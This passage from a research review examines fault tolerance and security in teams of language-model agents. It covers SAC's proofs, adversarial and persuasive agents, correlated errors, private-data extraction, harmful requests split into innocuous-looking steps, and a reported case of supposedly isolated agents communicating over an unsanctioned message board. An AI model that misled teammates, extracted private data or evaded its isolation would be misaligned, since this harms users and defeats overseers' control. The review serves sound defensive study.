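If a reliable agent i keeps neighbour k's answer, that answer scores at least as high as some reliable agent's answer. When k's answer scores at least as high as i's own, i is that reliable agent. When it scores lower, i must have discarded the answers of F other neighbours that score no higher than k's. Together with k, that makes F + 1 neighbours, at least one of which is reliable.

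This guarantee is fairly weak because it compares the answers' scores, not their correctness. An agent that misjudges the problem may score a false answer 0.9 and the true one 0.3. The proof also uses (F + 1)-robustness only to ensure that every agent has at least F + 1 neighbours, so that some answer survives the filter. The "two groups" graph meets this condition for F up to 3, although it is only 1-robust.

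The second property is that if every agent ignores up to F of its neighbours, some agent can still reach all the others along the remaining links. Removing up to F incoming links per agent lowers r by at most F, so the graph remains at least 1-robust. Every 1-robust graph contains an agent that can reach all the others. Lee and colleagues conclude that the reliable agents stay connected to each other after filtering.

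The remaining paths may run through malicious agents, so that conclusion doesn't follow. In the earlier attack on the second-neighbour ring of 20 agents, the ring is 2-robust and each normal agent has one malicious neighbour, as the bound with F = 1 allows. But if agents 2 and 5 discard the answers from agents 20 and 7, all information from the rest of the ring reaches agents 2 to 5 through the malicious agents 1 and 6.

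The classical theorem for this local bound requires (2F + 1)-robustness, and (F + 1)-robustness is sufficient only when no agent is bad. Lee and colleagues set F = 3 in most of their experiments. The theorem then requires a 7-robust graph, which needs at least 13 agents, but their experiments used seven or nine.

The classical theorem also has a stronger conclusion. It guarantees that the normal agents converge under W-MSR, because each one gives at least some fixed weight to every value it keeps. In SAC, a language model writes each agent's next answer and may ignore all the answers the agent has kept. Neither property implies that the agents will agree or that their answers will improve, so the evidence for SAC is experimental.

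### SAC and CP-WBFT on three graphs

Most of the experiments used seven agents: four on a stronger model, two on a weaker one, and one adversary. The adversary sent a weak model's answer to an unrelated question and, under CP-WBFT, claimed a confidence of 1.0. The test on HMMT-25, a set of competition problems, instead used four GPT-5.6-sol agents and three adversaries.

The table shows how often the majority of the honest agents was right after six rounds. The three figures are for the 4-robust graph with the fewest links, the complete graph, and a random graph. HMMT-25 has no result for the random graph.

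| Questions | Stronger model | Its accuracy before any exchange | CP-WBFT | SAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 from MATH | GPT-4o-mini | 77–81% | 38, 49, 42% | 79, 78, 78% |
| MATH-500 | Qwen3-4B | 68% | 50, 47, 50% | 73, 75, 73% |
| 30 commonsense | GPT-5 | 83–84% | 27, 17, 23% | 80, 83, 77% |
| AIME 2025 | Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 74–78% | 0, 0, 0% | 83, 77, 80% |
| HMMT-25 | GPT-5.6-sol | 100% | 10, 10% | 93, 93% |

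SAC is clearly better than CP-WBFT under this attack, but the attack targets the self-reported confidence that CP-WBFT relies on and SAC ignores. Compared with a more demanding baseline, a strong agent that ignores all messages, SAC mostly preserves the strong agents' initial accuracy. It did slightly worse than that on HMMT-25, where every GPT-5.6-sol agent started with the right answer but the majority ended up wrong on 7% of the problems. Weaker agents gained more, with their accuracy on MATH-500 rising from about 43% to between 55% and 60%.

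The experiments provide little evidence about the graph condition. A 4-robust graph on seven agents has at least 18 of the 21 possible links, so the three graphs were nearly identical. Tests with nine agents included somewhat sparser graphs, but these were also 4-robust. Researchers would have to run SAC on graphs that lack (F + 1)-robustness to find out whether it matters.

### Attacks that look ordinary

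An answer to the wrong question, like an extreme number, is easy to reject. Lee and colleagues tested only one type of attack, which they list as a limitation. A later test suggests that more skilful attackers do much more damage. In *Persuasion from Within*, Ju, Sun and colleagues (2026) found that a malicious agent trained to persuade others cut the agreement rate among Qwen3.5-9B agents from 46% to 14% and remained effective under existing Byzantine defences.

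Filtering text by how unusual it looks is also difficult. *Certifiable Semantic Agreement Among LLM Agents* (Xu, Ounis and colleagues, 2026) turned agents' explanations into lists of numbers that represent their meaning and measured the distances between them. Honest explanations differed from one another by more than the attacks shifted them, so a filter loose enough to keep the honest ones also let most of the subtler attacks through. A tighter output format cut the spread of honest answers by a factor of about 20, and the attacks then stood out. This is a reason to have agents exchange structured answers where the task allows it.

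Xu, Ounis and colleagues also object to calling SAC and similar methods consensus protocols in the fault-tolerance sense, because these methods don't produce a single certified outcome. SAC leaves each agent with its own final answer, and those answers may still differ.

### Shared errors and the bound F

In SAC, an agent that gives a wrong answer by mistake counts towards F. F must therefore cover all the agents that are wrong on the same question, as well as any attackers. How large that number can be depends on whether the agents make their mistakes independently.

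Suppose seven agents on a complete graph are each wrong on 20% of questions, and F = 3. If their errors are independent, four or more agents are wrong on only 3.3% of questions. With 21 agents and F = 10, the chance that more than F are wrong falls to about 0.1%. But if all the agents make the same mistakes, more than F are wrong on 20% of questions in both cases, so adding agents doesn't help.

Language models' errors are partly correlated. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option about 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choices. Models from the same developer shared more errors, but so did more accurate models, even from different developers. Mixing models from different developers should therefore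 reduce shared errors, but perhaps by less as models improve.

Copies of a single model are much closer to the bad extreme. If any two agents' votes have correlation c, then n agents are worth only

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)c}$$

independent voters. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) gives this formula and reports correlations between 0.53 and 0.97 for repeated answers from one model. At 0.53, seven agents are worth 1.7 independent voters, and no number of agents is worth more than 1.9. At 0.97, seven agents are worth barely more than one.

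The formula can underestimate how well voting works. If the wrong answers are spread over many values, the right answer may still get the most votes. An agent that has found a correct step can also show it to others, who can check it. Neither helps much when the model strongly favours one wrong answer.

In *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, Li and Hai (2026) used a mathematical model to derive the lowest error rate that majority voting can reach when agents share errors. They then fitted an extended version of the model to 174,384 votes by 28 language models. On questions not used for the fit, the extended model explained 97% of the variation in committees' losses, while a model with independent errors explained 84%.

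SAC is particularly vulnerable to shared misconceptions because the same model writes the answers and scores them. If all the honest agents share a misconception, they will give the wrong answer a high score and may discard the only correct one. Lee and colleagues describe the same failure for a single overconfident agent. Kim and colleagues found that when one model graded others, it overrated those less accurate than itself, because it marked their answers correct whenever they made the same mistake it did.

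*The Honest Quorum Problem* (He and Yu, 2026) proposes adding a second limit to the usual limit f on malicious agents. The second limit, e, is the maximum number of rule-following agents that will approve the same invalid action, at a chosen level of confidence. An invalid action can then collect at most f + e approvals, so requiring more than f + e approvals blocks it. With ten agents, f = 1 and e = 4, an action needs six approvals. If e is 9, as it might be for copies of one model, even unanimous approval isn't enough.

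Unlike F in the classical theorems, e must be measured on particular models and tasks. He and Yu warn that an average over typical tasks can mislead, because an attacker who knows which models the agents use can choose the rare tasks on which they fail together.

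## Team structures of language-model agents under faults and attacks

Many teams of language-model agents divide a job, such as writing a program or filling in web forms, instead of agreeing on a single value. Their links carry instructions and finished work as well as opinions, and some agents have authority over others. Two teams with the same graph can therefore react very differently to a faulty agent or a harmful request.

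### Common team structures

| Team | Graph | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Chain | Each agent passes its work to the next, usually one way | The last agent delivers the result |
| Star | A hub exchanges messages with every other agent | The hub, often called an orchestrator, hands out tasks and collects results |
| Tree | Each agent except the top one has a single superior | Each superior directs the agents below it |
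| Flat team or mesh | Every pair can exchange messages | Nobody in particular |

A flat team's graph is complete, but a single run may use only a few of its links. In a star, the outer agents receive messages only from the hub, so what the hub passes on can matter as much as the links.

### One faulty agent in six existing systems

*On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), first posted in 2024, is one of the earliest comparisons. The researchers took six existing systems of two to five agents and introduced errors through one agent in each. One method rewrote the agent's instructions so that it did its usual job but added errors that were hard to notice. The other left the agent unchanged and altered its messages, by default corrupting a fifth of the lines or sentences in each.

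The systems ran on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o and worked on programming, mathematics, translation and judging texts, all scored from 0 to 100. The average score fell by 5.5 points in hierarchical teams, 10.5 in flat teams and 23.7 in linear teams (chains). The ranking was the same for both models and both methods. The exact losses are less certain, because the paper's conclusion reports larger losses for hierarchical teams, 12.1% and 9.2% for the two methods.

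Huang and colleagues attribute the hierarchical teams' advantage to a higher-level agent that sees several versions of the same piece of work. In one of these systems, two agents debate and a third judges. A chain usually has only one agent for each step, so the next agent receives a single version and has nothing to compare it with.

The comparison can't separate this effect from other differences between the systems. One of the flat systems has only two agents, so the faulty one is half the team, and its single two-way link could also be called a chain. One linear and one flat system worked only on programming, where errors cost 22.6 points on average, compared with 4.7 in translation. Both hierarchical systems did all four tasks, which may make them look more tolerant than they are.

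Even with the graph unchanged, a faulty agent did more damage when other agents took instructions from it. In the two-agent system, the programming score was 29.3 when the agent writing the code was faulty and 25.3 when the agent giving it instructions was. In a five-agent chain, the score was 26.8 with a faulty engineer and 22.0 with a faulty product manager.

### One persuasive attacker among six agents

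*NetSafe* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) made a more even comparison, in which every team had six agents running on GPT-4o-mini and every agent had the same job. Each agent first answered a question alone. In each of ten rounds, it then read its neighbours' answers and reasons and answered again. One agent argued for a false answer, and the researchers measured the accuracy of the other five.

The published graph measures for this study's "star" match a hub whose five outer agents also form a ring, rather than a plain star, with the attacker at the hub. According to the same measures, the attacker is at the end of the chain and at the top of the tree. The last three columns show the honest agents' accuracy after ten rounds.

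| Team | Links | Attacker's position | True-or-false facts | Commonsense | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | 5 | End | 84.2% | 65.4% | 83.7% |
| Tree | 5 | Top | 75.0% | 57.5% | 83.0% |
| Ring | 6 | Any | 78.2% | 61.4% | 83.9% |
| Star with outer ring | 10 | Hub | 66.8% | 53.5% | 84.8% |
| Complete graph | 15 | Any | 80.4% | 58.3% | 85.8% |

All teams started at 93% to 95% on facts, so the attacker lowered the chain's score by about 9 points and that of the star with an outer ring by about 28. Yu and colleagues conclude that highly connected teams are more vulnerable. The table only weakly supports this. The complete graph has the most links, but it came second on facts and first on mathematics, and the tree did worse than the ring despite having one link fewer.

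The attacker's share of what each agent reads may explain part of the pattern. An attacker at the hub of the star reaches all five honest agents directly, as does an attacker in the complete graph. But each honest agent also hears from four other honest agents in the complete graph, and from only two in the star with an outer ring. Adding honest agents to that star doesn't help in this respect, because each one still hears from the attacker and two honest agents. When Yu and colleagues raised the number of honest agents from seven to nine, accuracy on facts fell from 74.9% to 71.1%.

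The first version of *NetSafe* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) also compared a single agent's accuracy in a chain and a ring. Agent 6 is at the far end of the chain from the attacker, but the ring has one extra link, which makes them neighbours. That link lowered agent 6's accuracy by about 10 points.

The graph mattered much less when the attackers' messages were openly objectionable. Honest agents recognised biased statements almost perfectly in all five teams. On a complete graph with five agents producing harmful text, the one honest agent had a toxicity score of 0.097, compared with an average of 0.920 for the attackers. The language model's training stopped this material from spreading across any link, but it could not stop plausible false facts.

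### What the graph measures predicted

Yu and colleagues compared the final accuracies with three graph measures: efficiency (the average of 1/distance mentioned earlier), the attacker's eigenvector centrality (which is high when the attacker's neighbours are well connected), and the share of shortest paths that involve the attacker.

Yu and colleagues used Kendall's tau, which is 1 if two rankings agree on every pair of teams and −1 if they disagree on every pair. Averaged over the three kinds of question, tau was 0.067 for efficiency, −0.567 for centrality and 0.367 for the path share. They conclude that only the path share was somewhat useful, and that judging a team's safety requires extensive experiments.

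However, the signs in this comparison are inconsistent. The score for centrality is negative because teams with a more central attacker had lower accuracy, which is what a good measure of risk should show. The score for the path share is positive only because the calculation counts a low share as a prediction of high accuracy. If low centrality is counted the same way, its score becomes 0.567, the best of the three.

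Centrality ranked the teams almost perfectly on facts and commonsense questions. It scored 0.9 on both, short of 1 only because the ring and the complete graph have the same centrality. It did not predict the ranking on mathematics, where all the teams finished within three points of each other.

The spectral radius ρ and the algebraic connectivity λ2 rank the five graphs in the same order as efficiency does, so they are no more useful than efficiency. Neither depends on the attacker's position. Centrality does, but each team had only one attacker position, so these results can't show whether centrality is more informative to a designer than the team's name. A better test would vary the attacker's position within each graph.

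### Private information and distance

Liu, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Topology Matters*, tested agent teams for leaks of private information. They gave one agent, the target, an invented document containing personal details. Another agent, the attacker, tried to get these details by presenting its questions as part of the team's task. The team exchanged messages for up to ten rounds, and the researchers counted how many of the 104 details the attacker's final message revealed.

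They varied the positions of the attacker and the target on six graphs: the chain, tree, ring, star, star with an outer ring, and complete graph. The table groups their results for six agents running on Llama-3.1-70B by the distance between attacker and target.

| Steps from target to attacker | Details leaked, across all placements and graphs |
|---|---|
| 1 | 21.8–30.8% |
| 2 | 7.1–15.7% |
| 3 | 3.5–6.4% |
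| 4 | 2.2–4.8% |
| 5 | 1.3% |

The distance between attacker and target predicted leakage much better than the type of team structure did. Leakage in a chain was 22% to 28% when the attacker was next to the target, about the same as in a complete graph, but 1.3% when they were at opposite ends. Most of the details that leaked did so in the first two or three rounds.

The study's chain, tree and star teams all have five links, so they can also be compared without a difference in link count. Average leakage was 13.0% in the chain, 15.1% in the tree and 23.2% in the star. Leakage rose as the average distance between two agents fell, from 2.3 steps in the chain to 2.1 in the tree and 1.7 in the star.

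These averages exaggerate the star's weakness because they give each kind of placement equal weight. On a star, the target is the hub in one kind, the attacker is the hub in another, and both are outer agents in the third. If the attacker and target were chosen at random, both would be outer agents two thirds of the time. Weighting the results accordingly lowers the star's average to 18.0% and raises the ring's from 17.0% to 19.2%.

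The small difference between the star and the ring is probably noise, since the three placements that Liu and colleagues tested on the complete graph gave results from 22.4% to 27.6%, even though all placements on that graph are equivalent. The chain still leaks least after reweighting, which supports keeping an untrusted agent far from private data.

### Harmful requests from the user

In *Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security*, Hagag, Anderson and colleagues (2026) studied a different threat, in which all the agents are honest but the user asks for something harmful. Safety then depends on whether any agent refuses. They adapted three sets of harmful tasks: 100 in a web browser (BrowserART), 160 in programming (RedCode-Gen) and 44 on a computer desktop (OS-Harm).

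The table shows the share of harmful tasks that a single GPT-4o agent and three teams of specialists each completed, so lower is better. The star team had an orchestrator and four specialists, while the chain and mesh teams had four agents each.

| Tasks | Single agent | Star | Chain | Mesh |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Browser | 10.0% | 31.0% | 16.0% | 7.0% |
| Programming | 9.4% | 17.5% | 42.5% | 20.6% |
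| Desktop | 4.5% | 9.1% | 15.9% | 13.6% |

Which team was safest depended on the task. In the browser, the mesh was the safest team, safer even than a single agent, and the star was the most dangerous. On the other two task sets, the star was the safest team and the chain the most dangerous, but all three teams were less safe than a single agent. The desktop results are the least certain because they rest on few completed harmful tasks: four by the star, six by the mesh and seven by the chain.

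Hagag and colleagues explain these results by the stage at which agents refuse. An agent can refuse while planning, when it can see the whole request, or later, when it receives one step to carry out. In the browser, agents in the mesh refused 78% of harmful requests during planning, compared with 45% in the star. Agents in the mesh could see the user's goal, while the star's specialists received instructions such as filling in one field of a form, which look harmless by themselves.

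On programming tasks, a single agent refused 84.4% of requests during planning, while the chain, whose agents designed, coded, reviewed and tested in turn, refused only 8.1%. Hagag and colleagues suggest that this familiar sequence made harmful requests look like ordinary specifications by the time they reached the later agents. The star refused 25.6% during planning and another 31.9% during execution, so its specialists caught some requests that the orchestrator had accepted.

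The mesh's safety in the browser came with a lower completion rate on ordinary tasks, 81.0% compared with the star's 97.6%. When all its agents could read a shared record of the team's work, the mesh also completed 97.6% of ordinary tasks, and the share of harmful tasks it completed rose by only one percentage point, to 8%. In this case, a designer could therefore make the team much more useful without changing the links.

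### The same graph with different roles

A designer who concludes from such studies that one graph is safer than another has to assume that the teams differed only in their links, that the agents use only the links in the specified graph, and that the results carry over to stronger models.

Teams with identical links can differ as much in how often they complete harmful requests as teams with different links. Hagag and colleagues tested an orchestrator with a single assistant, so the graph always had two agents and one link. On programming tasks, the pair completed 14.4% of harmful requests when the orchestrator handed over a rough plan and 25.0% when it gave one step at a time. On browser tasks, the effect was reversed, with 5% completed under a rough plan and 3% under single steps.

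Huang and colleagues found a larger effect in a three-agent chain that writes programs. The chain scored 76.2 without errors and 43.3 with one faulty agent. Telling every agent that it could challenge what it received raised the score to 70.7 without changing the links. Adding an inspector that read and corrected all messages brought it to 75.0, recovering 96.4% of the loss. The inspector changes the graph because every message now passes through it, so a malicious inspector could alter all of them.

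A team can also learn whom to trust. Ebrahimi, Dehghankar and Asudeh (2025), in *An Adversary-Resistant Multi-Agent LLM System via Credibility Scoring*, give each agent a credibility score c, which starts at 0.5. After every question, the score changes to

$$c_{\text{new}}=c\,(1+\eta\,s\,r)$$

Here r is a reward between −1 and 1 for the team's answer, s is the agent's contribution to that answer, and η sets how fast scores change. With η = 0.2, an agent with a score of 0.5 that contributed half of a completely wrong answer drops to 0.45. A coordinator then gives more weight to answers from agents with higher scores.

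The teams had five agents, three of which deliberately introduced subtle errors. On school mathematics questions, credibility scores raised a chain's accuracy from 23% to 43% with the small model Llama 3.2. The scores helped with almost every model, task and team structure, but lowered accuracy by 7 percentage points for one chain that answered research questions.

A malicious majority is far beyond what the classical theorems allow, but this method adds two trusted parts that those theorems don't assume: a separate language model that grades the answers and an honest coordinator that combines them. The team therefore resembles a star with a trusted hub more than the graph that connects its five members. An agent could still earn a high score on easy questions and later lie on an important one.

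Researchers would therefore have to vary roles and links together to isolate the effect of either. *MASTER* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a framework for exploring both. Researchers also need to control the number of messages. In the experiments of Yu and colleagues and Liu and colleagues, agents read every neighbour's reply, so six agents read a total of 30 replies per round on a complete graph and ten on a chain.

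### The graph in use

Agents may communicate through channels missing from the designer's diagram. In their survey of ways to keep agents and their inputs separate, *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety*, Jing, Hu and colleagues (2026) point out that agents can forward or summarise each other's messages and store them in shared memory. If every agent can read and write the same memory, information can pass between any two of them, even if the diagram shows no link between them.

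Agents that are meant to be isolated can also end up communicating. The evaluation group METR (August 2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...*, found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation had communicated through an unsanctioned message board. A graph with no links would have misrepresented those agents, so no guarantee calculated from it would have applied.

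An extra channel, such as shared memory, can make a team more or less safe depending on its structure. On programming tasks, Hagag and colleagues found that shared memory raised the share of harmful tasks the star completed from 17.5% to 23.8%, but lowered the mesh's share from 20.6% to 15.0%. The agents in the mesh refused more often during execution, perhaps because they could see what the code as a whole was for.

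A drawing can also show links that agents never use. In the mesh, each agent chooses which other agent to call, so one run might look like a chain and another like a star. To calculate distances or centrality for such a team, a designer would need a record of the messages its agents sent, including anything they exchanged through files or memory.

Some defences control what information passes over the links. *AgentSafe* (2025) restricts agents' access to data according to its sensitivity. In tests on chains, rings, trees and complete graphs of 4 to 10 agents, it kept the measured effect of attacks between 35 and 50. Without it, the measure reached 77.7 on a ring of nine agents.

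Other defences change the links while the team is working. *TopoSHIELD* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents one that adapts the graph to the current risk. It cut toxicity by 58% on GPT-4o, and the team still succeeded at more than 90% of its tasks. For teams like this, a measure calculated once on the original graph soon goes out of date.

### Stronger models

The graph matters less when each agent reliably refuses harmful requests. In the browser tests by Hagag and colleagues, GPT-5.4 completed 3% of harmful tasks in a star and none in a chain or a mesh. On programming tasks, it completed 1.2% in a chain and none in the other teams. These differences are too small to rank the structures.

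The ranking of team structures changed with the model. In the browser, Qwen3-VL was most dangerous in a star, as GPT-4o was, completing 37% of harmful tasks. Llama 70B completed 36% in a mesh and 35% in a star, so the mesh lost the safety advantage it had with GPT-4o. Claude Sonnet 4 completed 5% in a mesh and 1% in a star.

Private information leaks in a similar pattern. With Llama-3.1-70B, average leakage in six-agent teams ranged from 13.0% on the chain to 25.3% on the complete graph. With GPT-4o, it ranged only from 2.2% to 4.5%. With GPT-4o-mini, the tree leaked most, although it was among the safest graphs with Llama. When few details leak, chance has more influence on how the graphs rank.

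Greater ability can also increase the risk. On the desktop, a single GPT-4o agent completed 2% of ordinary tasks and 4.5% of harmful ones, while a single GPT-5.4 agent completed 42% and 11.4%. GPT-4o may therefore have completed few harmful tasks partly because it struggled to use a desktop. With GPT-5.4, the star and the mesh each completed 6.8% of the harmful tasks, less than the single agent, whereas with GPT-4o every team completed more than the single agent. The GPT-5.4 result is weak evidence that these teams are safer, because each completed only two fewer harmful tasks than the single agent (three instead of five). But it shows that a designer can infer little about a newer model from GPT-4o's ranking.
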